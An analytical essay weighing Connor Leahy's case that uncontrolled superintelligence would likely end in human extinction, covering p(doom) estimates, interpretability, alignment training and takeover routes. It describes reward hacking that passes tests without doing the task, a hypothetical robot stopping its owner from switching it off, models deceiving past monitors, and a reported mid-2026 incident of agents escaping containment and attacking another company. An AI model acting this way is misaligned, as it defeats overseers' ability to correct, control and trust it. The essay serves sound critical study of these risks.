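# Connor Leahy's case that superintelligence would by default end in human extinction

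## What Leahy claims and what the 90% figure means

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and campaigner who argues that the leading AI companies are on course to build machines more capable than all of humanity, and that with present methods this would most likely end in human extinction. Others made this argument before Leahy's career began. Leahy came to it by building language models and now presents it to legislators professionally.

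In 2019, as a student, Leahy trained a rough copy of GPT-2 from a college dormitory room. OpenAI had initially withheld the full-size version of this text-generating model. In *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, in August 2026, Leahy told Democracy Now! that they had hoped to understand such a system by building one, but that they had built it without coming to understand it. In July 2020 they co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that set out to reproduce OpenAI's larger GPT-3 and released some of the earliest openly available large language models. Conjecture, an AI safety company, followed in March 2022, and Leahy ran it until 2026. That March they announced that Conjecture was winding down and that they were joining ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, as its US director. Despite their work at EleutherAI,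 Leahy now regards the open release of powerful models as a danger in itself.

### The terms

Leahy uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that can do everything a human can do at a computer. This definition is fairly modest because it doesn't require a body or consciousness, and it requires only the range of skills of one competent person, not a genius.

Leahy has defined superintelligence in slightly different ways. In November 2024, on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, they described it as a system smarter than all of humanity. A year later, Leahy told Canadian MPs that it means AI that is more competent than all humans at all relevant cognitive tasks and also "capable of acting beyond human oversight and control" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*,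 2025). If the capacity to escape control is part of the definition, then the claim that a superintelligence could escape control is true by definition, and the dispute becomes whether the systems companies are trying to build would have that capacity. The shorter definition is a fairer test of the argument because it leaves open whether a superintelligence could escape control.

Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue what people want, even when they ask for the wrong thing. Leahy illustrated this in *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking. If you asked an aligned system to shoot you in the foot, it would refuse and bring you flowers, whereas a system that merely obeys would take off your whole leg. Leahy added that people did not know how to build an aligned system, or even where to start.

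The last term is p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. The term seems to have originated in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI risk, and it spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. The general public learned of it later. In September 2026, the Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, had helped set off the panic.

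### The claim in Leahy's words

In a single answer in the 2023 conversation with Greenberg, Leahy said that if things continue on the current path, "it's game over, and there will be no good outcome", but also that "the future is not yet decided". They thought that humanity had already lost in many possible histories, but not in this one. Leahy started to call themselves optimistic about stopping the companies, then withdrew the word and said only that stopping them was possible.

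Leahy said that once people build unaligned agentic systems (AIs that pursue goals by acting in the world, not just answering questions), everyone soon dies. When Greenberg asked whether he meant sufficiently powerful systems, Leahy agreed that there was some threshold. His claim therefore does not cover every badly behaved AI agent, and the many such agents that exist today do not refute it.

Leahy worded the claim more precisely in 2024, telling the Future of Life Institute podcast, "If you build ASI [artificial superintelligence] and it is not controlled, it's game over." Leahy explained that "game over" meant humanity would no longer have any causal effect on the future, "whether we die immediately or we hang around for a little bit". Leahy compared the survivors to chimps in a zoo, and guessed that the AI would probably stop feeding them. Leahy therefore sees the permanent loss of control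 as the disaster, and expects it to lead to extinction sooner or later.

That distinction also appears in Leahy's April 2026 testimony to a Canadian Senate committee, though it is easy to miss. "If a superintelligence is built, humanity will lose control over its future," Leahy says in the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications' *Evidence* (2026). He calls it only "likely" that such systems, wanting our resources for instance, would outcompete humanity and drive it to extinction.

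Leahy told Canadian MPs in December 2025 that if superintelligent systems existed "and if we did not control them", it was hard to imagine a future that went well. In the hearing before Canadian senators, Leahy left out the condition about control. Leahy can omit it because they believe nobody can currently control such a system, so building one would mean losing control of it. Anyone who doubts that premise would need to restore the condition, and most of the disagreement is about whether such systems can be controlled.

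By August 2026 Leahy was calling the systems in development "adversaries" rather than tools or weapons. Their prediction was again conditional. They told Democracy Now! that "if it continues at this pace", companies will build systems that people can neither compete with nor control. Leahy could not imagine that going well, and has repeatedly said some version of this. Failing to imagine a good outcome is a reason for worry, perhaps a strong one, but it does not establish that good outcomes are rare.

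Leahy's central claim has hardly changed in three years. Leahy says that disaster will follow if companies build superintelligence before anyone can control it, and that they will do so if nobody intervenes. This describes the default outcome, if development continues as it is. It does not imply that humanity should never build AGI. Asked about that in 2024, Leahy said that the choice belonged to humanity, not to Leahy, and that private corporations should not make it in the foreseeable future.

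### Where "90%+" comes from

A widely consulted online table of p(doom) estimates lists Leahy's as "90%+" as of 22 November 2024, citing a Future of Life Institute podcast episode published that day. Leahy gives no probability of doom in the episode, which lasts almost two hours. The closest mention of 90% refers to AI's abilities. Leahy imagines AI going "from the 90% to 100%" of human ability, after which they expect a developer to be able to run a million copies and overtake humanity.

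In the episode's discussion of what superintelligence would do, where an estimate would naturally fall, Leahy describes an outcome without giving a probability. Leahy expects a period of confusing events that nobody can quite explain, ending in people's disappearance, and calls this their "mainline prediction". That phrase normally means the outcome someone thinks most likely, so it is compatible with a probability of 60% as well as 90%.

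The table attributes the 90% figure to Leahy, but the source it cites doesn't show that he gave it. None of the statements quoted above contains a percentage either. The figure is not an absurd reading of his tone, since "there will be no good outcome" is about as close to certainty as ordinary speech gets. But that sentence described the current path, and the table gives the figure without any condition.

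Leahy's case for intervention does not require a probability as high as 90%. On Clearer Thinking, Leahy argued that if the people running a company believe its work has a 10% or 20% chance of wiping out humanity and carry on regardless, society should stop them, as it would take away a drunk driver's keys.

### Why a high figure and a campaign can go together

It may seem odd to give humanity less than one chance in ten and then spend one's days briefing politicians. A rough calculation removes most of the puzzle. Treat p(doom) as the product of two factors:

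p(doom) ≈ (chance that someone builds superintelligence before anyone can control it) × (chance of disaster if they do)

The formula leaves out disasters that arrive by other routes, such as people misusing weaker systems, which would raise the total. To illustrate with invented numbers, not Leahy's, suppose both factors are 0.95 on the present course. Then p(doom) is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Now suppose governments agree to ban building superintelligence, and the ban is imperfect but still cuts the first factor to 0.5. The second factor stays at 0.95 because the ban has not made superintelligence any safer, so p(doom) falls to 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48.

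That is still a terrible number, but the ban has removed some 43 percentage points of risk. The reduction is so large because the second factor, the chance of disaster if superintelligence arrives early, is so high. For someone who puts that chance at only 0.2, the same ban lowers the total from 0.19 to 0.10, a gain of 9 points. Believing that superintelligence would be deadly is therefore a reason to campaign. Campaigning would be pointless if nothing could shift the first factor, but Leahy rejects that view. When a member of the House of Commons Standing Committee asked about regulating the risk globally, Leahy called the problem "tractable but hard".

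An unconditional "90%+" is a demanding estimate. Neither factor can be larger than 1, so the product exceeds 0.9 only if both factors do. A person would have to be more than 90% sure that companies will build superintelligence before anyone can control it, even after accounting for every political effort to stop them, and more than 90% sure of disaster if they succeed. A figure above 90% is even harder to reach if only extinction counts as doom. If permanent loss of control led to extinction four times in five (again an invented number), the 0.90 in the first example would drop to about 0.72.

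### How it compares, and whether the comparison means much

Taken at face value, the figure puts Leahy close to the top of the range even among people who work on the problem. Few people in the online table that lists Leahy give a higher estimate. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at more than 95%. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who has warned publicly about the risks, gives 20%, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives 10–25%. AI researchers at large have given lower estimates. In a 2023 survey, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within the next hundred years was 5%, and the mean was 14.4%.

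Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI models on human feedback, is a useful comparison because he has given separate estimates for different outcomes. In 2023 he put the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%. He put human extinction and an AI takeover at about 20% each, with some overlap between the two. His p(doom) is therefore four or ten times the median of the 2023 survey, depending on which estimate one quotes.

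This kind of ambiguity is the main complaint against p(doom) as a measure, made by Isaac King, among others, in the January 2024 LessWrong post *Stop talking about p(doom)*. People who give a figure may disagree about which outcomes count as doom, how long a period the figure covers, and what they are assuming. Published figures do differ in these ways. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave a figure of more than 10% for human extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50%, but on the assumption that someone creates superintelligence, so his figure corresponds to the second factor in the calculation above, not the product. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, has given both more than 50% as a personal impression and 10–20% with everything considered. It makes little sense to rank these figures against one another.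 Some critics go further and say that people give a p(doom) mostly to show that they belong among those who have thought seriously about the risk.

The complaint applies fully to "90%+", since the table gives no definition, period or condition for it, and the cited source cannot supply them. It applies much less to Leahy's own statements, which name the condition (development continues as now) and describe the outcome (humanity permanently loses its say over the future, with extinction likely to follow). They are vaguer about time, though Leahy plainly has years in mind, not a century. A figure of 90% or more reasonably represents Leahy's view of how likely that outcome is if development continues as now. These statements do not support using the figure as a forecast of what will happen once governments and the public have had a chance to respond, and that reading is hard to reconcile with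 Leahy's insistence that the matter is still undecided.

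## Why Leahy thinks superintelligence cannot yet be controlled

Leahy thinks nobody can yet control a superintelligence because of how developers make AI, so the argument would apply to any company using today's methods, however careful its staff. The longest written version of the case is *The Compendium*, which Leahy published with four co-authors in 2024. In interviews, Leahy has also had to defend individual steps of the argument and has sometimes made concessions.

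### Grown, not written

In June 2025, on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification, Leahy defined AI as software that can do things people do not know how to write as code. Early AI researchers mostly tried to write the code anyway. They gave their programs logical rules, and anyone could follow the chain of rules that led to an answer. Leahy said these programs were easier to understand but brittle, and that most did not work very well.

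Today's systems are neural networks. A network is in effect a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a language model, developers start with random weights and have the network predict the next word in a piece of text. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the prediction, and the training program moves the weight a little in that direction:

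new weight = old weight − (step size) × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Nobody chooses the final weights or documents what each one does. This is what Leahy means when he says that AI is "grown".

When ordinary software misbehaves, an engineer can look for the faulty line and change it. Leahy told Clearer Thinking in 2023 that they could neither explain why GPT had given a particular answer nor patch the model. Asking the model did not help, Leahy said, because if you delete GPT-4's explanation of its own answer and generate another, you often get a completely different story. Leahy also pointed out that OpenAI's engineers had tried very hard to stop ChatGPT from saying bad things, but when it launched, Twitter users got around their efforts in about two hours. Leahy thought the engineers were brilliant and blamed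 the failure on an unsolved scientific problem.

Ignorance of how an AI system works matters so much to Leahy's case because it leaves developers with nothing but testing. Testing can be enough to control something nobody can explain, as when doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown what it did. Leahy accepts trying a system out when it is a chatbot that may say something silly, but not when it is a powerful agent that writes code and manipulates people. This seems right as far as it goes. Trial and error works if the errors are survivable and the trials resemble real use. A superintelligence would put both conditions in doubt, since it would have options in the world that it never had in the laboratory.

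### How much anyone understands

Leahy told Greenberg that "we have no idea how these systems work", then amended this to "basically no idea" when Greenberg objected. Leahy did not think the problem was hopeless, and guessed that the greatest physicists would solve it in ten years or so if they dropped string theory and worked on neural networks instead. In August 2026 Leahy told Democracy Now! that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had recently estimated that people understand perhaps 3% of what goes on inside these models.

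Two pieces of research from late 2026 seem at first to contradict this. Both concern neurons, the small units that make up a network. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives into a single output, called its activation. Researchers generally believed that most neurons mix unrelated concepts, so studying them one at a time would reveal little. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, but he treated positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron may have one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic's researchers separately found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at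 once.

Cammarata's 90% and Amodei's 3% can both be reasonable because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is a share of components. Amodei's, as Leahy reports it, has no stated unit but seems to refer to the workings of the whole. Someone can know what most of the parts are for and still not know how they combine to produce a decision. Suppose a decision ran through a chain of 20 neurons, each with an independent 90% chance of having a clear job. The chance that all 20 had clear jobs would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. This only illustrates how quickly small gaps in knowledge of the parts can add up, since real networks are not such tidy chains and an investigator can often tolerate a few gaps.

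Readable neurons would still be useful for control. If certain neurons reliably became active when a model was deceiving its user, a developer could set an alarm on them without understanding anything else about the model. Investigators could also check a model's explanation of its behavior against what had happened inside it. Leahy said in 2023 that nobody could do this. But an alarm covers only the dangers someone thought to look for, and training a model against the alarm may produce one that deceives without setting it off. A developer could also know what a neuron represents without knowing how to give the model a different aim.

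"Basically no idea" was an exaggeration in 2023 and is now a poor description of what researchers know about the components. Leahy was more careful elsewhere in the same interview, saying that the field was in a "very, very primitive state" in explaining how models reach decisions or predicting what they will do in situations nobody has seen before. That description remains more accurate. The neuron findings help researchers explain models' decisions, but they help much less with predicting behavior in unfamiliar situations, which matters most for a system more capable than any before it.

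### Understanding what people want, and caring about it

Leahy agrees that a really intelligent machine would understand what we meant, but he questions whether it would care. Newcomers to the subject often object that such a machine, if asked to fetch coffee, would realize that nobody wanted it to trample the cat on the way. Leahy called this "a really great point" when Greenberg raised it. Even the ChatGPT of 2023 could give a good account of what its creators intended.

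An AI can understand what people want without aiming to provide it, because different pressures in training shape its knowledge and its aims. A network that predicts human writing well has to learn a lot about what people want, since they write about it so often. That knowledge is useful for any aim, just as a con artist can use knowledge of a victim's desires to deceive them.

Leahy cites jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's training, as evidence that current models do not care. ChatGPT was mostly polite and helpful with ordinary users, but Leahy said that with the right prompt, all of that went "completely out of the window". In early 2023, Leahy had compared the effect of training on human feedback to a smiley-face mask that stays on as long as nobody pushes too far.

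Jailbreaks show that a model's good behavior was fragile, but they are weaker evidence about the model's underlying aims. In a typical jailbreak, the model does what another human asks because it has been fooled or persuaded, as a gullible employee might be. That is a serious fault in a powerful system, but it is different from having aims of its own and hiding them, which is what the mask image assumes.

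Leahy accepts that a superintelligence could be benevolent. When Hagens suggested on The Great Simplification that a smarter being might also be wiser and kinder than us, Leahy replied that this was "totally possible", but that nobody knew how to make computers wise and hardly anyone was trying. His claim is about what people know now, so new results could overturn it.

### What reward teaches

In 2026 Leahy emphasized reinforcement learning more than before. In this method, developers reward a system for actions that score well. Language models first learn by predicting text, and developers then use reinforcement learning to make them better at carrying out tasks. Leahy told Democracy Now! that much of the "crazy" behavior of current systems comes from reinforcement learning, and compared it to training a dog with treats.

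The score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Suppose a model learns to program by having its code run against a set of tests, earning 1 point if the code passes and 0 if it fails. To use invented numbers, say that honest code passes 60% of the time, while a trick that passes the tests without doing the task works 95% of the time. The trick then earns an average score of 0.95, compared with 0.60 for honest work. Because training depends on the score and not on what the developer intended, it will favor the trick once the model has stumbled on it.

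Now add a reviewer who catches the trick with probability c and takes away a point when that happens. The trick's average score becomes:

0.95 × (1 − c) − c = 0.95 − 1.95c

This falls below 0.60 once c exceeds about 0.18, so a reviewer who spots one trick in five makes honesty the better policy. Reinforcement learning does not have to produce cheats, and much depends on how well the people or programs scoring the work can judge it. Leahy's worry gets stronger as systems improve, because reviewers will find it harder to judge work beyond their own ability, and c will fall. Penalizing the tricks that reviewers catch also favors the tricks they miss, and better reviewing only partly solves this problem.

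Leahy goes further, telling Democracy Now! that people have known "since the 1980s" that systems trained in this way become "extremely sociopathic", because reward is the only thing they care about. This history is inaccurate. Researchers did develop much of the mathematics of modern reinforcement learning in the 1980s, but their programs learned tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Those programs did not represent other people at all, so the word "sociopathic" hardly applies to them. Researchers have, however, long known that a learning program will exploit a badly chosen score. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal but forgot to penalize it for moving away, and found that it rode in circles.

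Showing that reward shaped a system also does not show that reward is all the system cares about. Reward changes which behaviors a system repeats, but the system might come to want reward, want something that happened to go along with reward in training, or have nothing that deserves to be called a want. Leahy's own comparison with dogs fits his argument poorly, since dogs trained with treats do not generally turn into sociopaths. He could reply that dogs, unlike neural networks, come from a long line of social animals bred to live with people. But a language model has absorbed an immense amount of human writing before any reinforcement learning begins, and nobody has established how well that substitutes for the dogs' history.

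Leahy's main recent example is an incident in mid-2026. Leahy says that a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together for months on the company's network without anyone noticing, then left a secure environment and attacked another company, causing very little damage. If this account is accurate, containment and supervision clearly failed. The incident is weaker evidence about the agents' motives, because Leahy describes a plot but also says the agents were planning to do "who knows what".

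### Whether training can instill values

The best evidence against the mask comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at the company compared several ways of training older versions of the model to behave well. In one, they trained the model directly on cases resembling those in a test of misbehavior. In a less direct approach, they trained it to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, then looked at how it behaved when a fictional scenario put it in a dilemma of its own.

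The direct method raised scores on the test it resembled but did not improve results on separate audits, as we would expect if the model had only learned the test. The roundabout method cut misbehavior on the test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing temptation. Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped, as did stories about AIs behaving well.

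This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Leahy's view, that training only teaches a model to look good in the situations it trained on, because something carried over to a very different kind of situation. Leahy's 2023 remark that they did not even know where to start on building an aligned system is also dated, since teaching the reasons for good behavior, and not just examples of it, now looks like a place to start.

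These results fall well short of a guarantee. The models were older, the dilemmas were fictional, and a model that misbehaves at a rate of "about zero" on a test could still misbehave often enough to matter in use. As a rule of thumb, if a model misbehaves in none of n independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so a model that met such situations a million times a day could misbehave up to 3,000 times daily. Even this estimate assumes that real situations resemble the trials.

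Anthropic's own researchers do not regard the problem as solved. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that one obvious method generalized badly. Together, they suggest that values can sometimes carry over, but that developers cannot yet count on it. That may be good enough for a chatbot, but it is not for the systems Leahy's argument concerns, because nobody could correct them after a mistake.

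### Cognitive emulation

Leahy spent several years working on a different answer. Conjecture began with interpretability research and by 2023 had turned to what it called cognitive emulation, a plan for AI that reasons in steps a person can check. Many of its interpretability researchers left after the change. Conjecture's *Our Story* compares the idea to the approach of the Wright brothers, who worked on a glider that could fail without killing the pilot before they worked on the engine. In this comparison, language models are powerful engines that nobody has yet fitted to a safe aircraft.

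On Clearer Thinking, Leahy first described the plan as building systems as smart as humans "and no smarter". Greenberg pointed out that a chess computer is already smarter than any human at chess. Leahy agreed and offered a better definition: a system that solves problems the way humans do. It would be a piece of software with neural networks among its parts, not one large network. Someone who asked it for a computer program would also receive a record of the reasoning that produced the program, and could ask what evidence any step rested on. Unlike a chatbot's explanations, the record would show what actually caused the result.

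Leahy thought this was possible because human science already works this way. No one understands everything about a laptop, but for each part there is an engineer who could explain it, or a blueprint or a textbook. The thousands of people who cooperated to make the laptop could share ideas only through language, which is slow and imprecise, so each step had to be simple enough for another human to follow. He took this as proof that a system can reach the level of human science without leaps that humans cannot follow.

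Greenberg objected that scientists often start from a hunch they cannot explain, and spell out the reasoning only afterwards, to convince others. Leahy largely agreed. The neural networks would supply the hunches, and the written reasoning around them would be open to inspection. The system would still contain opaque parts, so its safety would depend on keeping each one small enough for someone to check its output. The written reasoning would also offer little protection unless somebody read it, and Leahy admitted that tracing a laptop back to its principles would take a massive amount of work.

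Leahy said that even a perfect version would be "a bounded system", not an aligned one. It would take all its aims from its user and do what it was told, including harmful things. It would also be easy to make unsafe. If someone ran it in a loop as an autonomous agent and told it to build nanotechnology, Leahy expected everyone to die. They added that breaking the safeguards would often make the system more powerful, which gives people a motive to break them. Leahy wanted to keep such a system under the kind of security that states use, and have it do the research needed to build an aligned one.

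A common reply to Leahy is that AI built on language models might follow instructions well enough to be safe, even if nobody ever aligns it perfectly. Leahy is closer to some of these critics than the rhetoric suggests, having also expected the first partial solutions to be obedient systems with no values of their own. But Leahy doubts that ordinary language models can be made reliably obedient, and expects obedience to end in disaster once such a system leaks.

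Conjecture was small for so large a task, with 20 people by its second anniversary, up from 7, according to Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture*. The company also made more confident claims in its publicity than Leahy, its chief executive, did. It told business customers that cognitive emulation solved the problem of getting models to act predictably, whereas Leahy had spoken in 2023 of a "hypothetical complete" system and said they were not certain the approach would work. Some outside observers thought the plan was a poor bet because a wholly separate way of building AI would help only if it succeeded outright. Other laboratories could have used Conjecture's interpretability findings in their own work. Other observers thought the field needed this sort of long shot.

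Conjecture was a small company, so its closure, which Leahy announced in *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, is weak evidence about whether its method could ever work. Leahy had never expected the method to be enough. As early as 2023, he and his colleagues were spending much of their time talking to policymakers and journalists, because they had become convinced that slowing AI down was both important and achievable. A bounded system would be safe only while everyone who had it followed the rules, and Conjecture could not have made other developers do that through engineering.

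## From loss of control to extinction

An AI that nobody could control might be only a nuisance, like a computer virus. But Leahy thinks a superintelligence would cause human extinction, even if it hated no one, because of what it would need to achieve almost any goal.

### The button, the obelisks and the ants

On Clearer Thinking, Leahy described an intelligent robot whose owner tells it to fetch coffee as fast as possible. It smashes through a wall and runs over the cats, and the owner reaches for the off button. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it stops the owner, although it has no fear of death and perhaps no consciousness.

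Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, meaning that it is useful for almost any final aim. Leahy's other examples are getting energy, learning about one's surroundings and becoming more intelligent.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and the robot has a 50% chance of stopping its owner from switching it off. Resisting is then worth 0.5 and giving in is worth 0. If a designer made giving in worth 0.8, this robot would give in. But a superintelligence would win nearly every time, so giving in would have to be worth almost as much as the coffee. If giving in were worth more than the coffee, the robot would have a reason to get itself switched off. This is a real difficulty for a machine that strictly weighs outcomes, though designers might find a way to build one that doesn't.

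Leahy called this the "old school" answer, and by 2023 he preferred a simpler one, that nobody will press the button. Companies' valuations depend on deploying AI widely, and hobbyists run open models on their own hardware. In Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM*, a German interview listed as 2025 but evidently from mid-2026, Leahy asked how anyone would pull the plug on Google. Its programs run on many servers, and its lawyers and guards would stop anyone who tried. This answer is easier to accept because it relies on how companies behave rather than on a guess about how a machine would reason.

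Leahy used the example of an AI with an arbitrary taste for giant obelisks to show how a harmless aim could lead to killing. The AI starts digging up mountains for stone. People object, and they have nuclear weapons, so the AI develops "the human equivalent of bug spray". Leahy compared this to people building a hydroelectric dam and drowning an ant colony in the valley, even though they have nothing against ants.

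Leahy's ant analogy is not enough to show that humans would go extinct. Dams drown colonies, but ants as a whole are doing well, because people do not want most of the places where ants live and no ant can threaten a dam. For humans to go extinct, the AI would have to want nearly everything or see the survivors as dangerous. Leahy includes both premises, since his obelisk builder wants as many obelisks as possible and humans have nuclear weapons. But those weapons are a reason to disarm people, not necessarily to kill them all, so his argument for extinction depends mostly on the AI wanting nearly everything.

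The Everlast interviewer raised an objection attributed to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, that a superintelligence would spread into the universe and have no interest in wiping us out. Leahy agreed that it would bear no malice, but compared humans to ants, which are still out of luck when we want a parking lot. Space holds far more stone than Earth, but an AI would start here and would have to give something up to leave Earth alone, so it would need a reason to do so.

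### People who stop and speedrunners who don't

Spencer Greenberg questioned whether an AI would pursue a goal without limit. He said that people who want money are not usually willing to end all life on Earth to get it. Leahy replied that most people do not optimize very hard. They put some effort into a career or a relationship, then settle for what they have. He expects AIs to be more like speedrunners, who put enormous effort into finishing a video game slightly faster. He argued that evolution made humans lazy because food was scarce, whereas developers train AIs to get high scores and have no reason to make them lazy.

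Greenberg preferred another explanation, that people have many competing drives which restrain one another, so even an Olympic athlete would not destroy the world to win a race. Leahy asked whether the athlete would trample an ants' nest for a gold medal, and Greenberg said of course. Leahy argued that competing drives protect only what the athlete cares about, and that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people. Leahy also thought laws would not help, because they work only while nobody is overwhelmingly strong. For example, no police force could stop a Superman who was not nice.

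Leahy thus accepted most of Greenberg's point, and the argument now rests more on the AI's indifference than on its relentless effort. Leahy also granted that a lazy AI was possible, though nobody was trying to build one. Today's agents usually finish a task and stop, but their owners may give them tasks that have no end. When Leahy tried an early version of AutoGPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it could set subgoals and act on them, the example goal provided was to make as much money as possible.

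There is now some evidence of instrumental goals outside thought experiments. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of agents at OpenAI that coordinated in mid-2026 to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Some also sacrificed themselves, which fits the example of the coffee robot, for which survival is only a means to an end, better than the idea of machines that value survival for its own sake.

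### How fast it could happen

Leahy expects AI to overtake humanity quickly, leaving people little time to respond. On The Great Simplification in 2025, Leahy imagined an AI as capable as the best scientist, running at 1,000 times human speed. In one day it would do 1,000 days of thinking, about 2.7 years' worth (Leahy said two). There could also be 100,000 copies, each sharing what it learned with all the others.

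The host, Nate Hagens, objected that scientists have to measure things, such as plankton in the ocean or the acidity of blood. Leahy agreed that this would slow some sciences, but said AI research was an exception because AI is software. Once an AI matched the best human engineers at AI research, it could build a better AI, which could build a better one still. Leahy expects this recursive self-improvement to level off eventually, but very far above where we are now.

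This deals with the plankton, but AI researchers run experiments too. A training run takes time on the chips, however fast the researcher thinks. If thinking takes up a share *f* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

With *f* at 90% and *s* at 1,000, the overall speed-up is about tenfold, so a day of work yields ten days of progress rather than 1,000. With *f* at 99%, it is about 91-fold. A better researcher also wastes fewer experiments, which would raise these figures. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI research into a year, so Leahy's argument can still hold without most of the thousandfold speed-up.

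The best measurement so far of how much AI development is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluation group, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that means AI has increased the earlier pace by roughly 70% (0.8 × 0.9).

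These figures apply to well-specified tasks and may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, AI seems to be speeding up its own development, though by much less than a thousandfold.

What happens next depends on whether the gains compound. Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each generation halves the time needed for the one after it. The times are then 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and the total never reaches 24 months. But if each generation also takes twice as much research as the last, the two effects cancel and every generation takes 12 months. Working from the METR report, Cotra (2026) finds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the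 acceleration compounds. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That favors Leahy's argument, but one year's data from one company cannot show how long the acceleration will last.

### The routes Leahy describes

Leahy dislikes giving concrete scenarios, because critics find a flaw in one detail and then dismiss the whole danger. He prefers a comparison with chess, where you cannot say which move a champion will beat you with, but you can say who will win. However, a chess champion starts with as many pieces as the opponent, while a new superintelligence would have no army and no factories, so it matters how it would get them.

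Greenberg suggested taking this in steps, asking whether 1,000 AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann could make a billion dollars, whether they could use the money to make 100,000 more, and whether those could build a drone army. Each step sounds plausible, but if each has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is only 0.8³, or about 51%. Leahy replied that drones were just one option, along with a synthetic pathogen or mass manipulation. If there were four independent routes with a 51% chance each, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. Real routes would not be independent, because an AI too weak to make the first billion would probably fail at the others too. With these invented numbers, the chance that at least one route succeeds is therefore between 51% and 94%.

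In Leahy's sudden version, AI systems improve their own software, hack the world's computers and seize its infrastructure before anyone can organize a defense. In the slower version, which Leahy told Hagens was more likely and "way more boring", people hand over control themselves. A company finds that an AI runs it better than its chief executive does, hedge funds and politicians start relying on AI as well, and those who hold back lose to competitors who use it.

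Leahy expects both versions to end in extinction, perhaps after a period of disempowerment. Leahy told Everlast AI that people might survive for one year or twenty, maintaining the infrastructure until there were enough robots to do it.

A third possibility is that whoever controls the superintelligence rules the world, which would disempower everyone else but not cause extinction. Leahy told Hagens there were "three large categories" of middling scenario, but clearly described only this one and extinction. Leahy called the first of these the optimistic case but does not expect it, because they regard a superintelligence as an adversary, not a weapon anyone could wield. If Leahy is wrong and developers can make a superintelligence obey, extinction becomes less likely and dictatorship more likely.

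Hagens asked Leahy how likely humans were to be extinct, or largely extinct, within 50 years. Leahy said the chance was "I don't know, 50 to 80%" if people did "literally nothing". That is lower than the "90%+" in the online table, which would make sense if Leahy also counts a permanent loss of control as doom.

### Would it trade with us?

A common objection is that agents with different aims usually do better by trading than by fighting. The Everlast interviewer raised a version of this objection, saying that technological revolutions have always created new jobs. Leahy answered that chimpanzees did not get jobs when humans came along.

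The economic argument is better than that reply suggests. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 1,000 programs or repair 100 machines, while a person can write one program or repair one machine. The AI gives up ten programs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the AI trades the person five programs for each repair, both gain. A trading partner can therefore be useful even if it is worse at everything, and people, unlike chimpanzees, can make contracts.

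Horses are a better example for Leahy's case. They had jobs for thousands of years, until engines did the same work for less than it cost to keep a horse. Trade guarantees some gain, but that gain may be too small to live on. Leahy made this point too when he told Everlast that humans need a lot of space, food and energy, and asked who would pay for it.

Trade also has to be more profitable than theft. An AI does better by trading if:

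value of trade > (chance of winning × value of what it could seize) − cost of fighting

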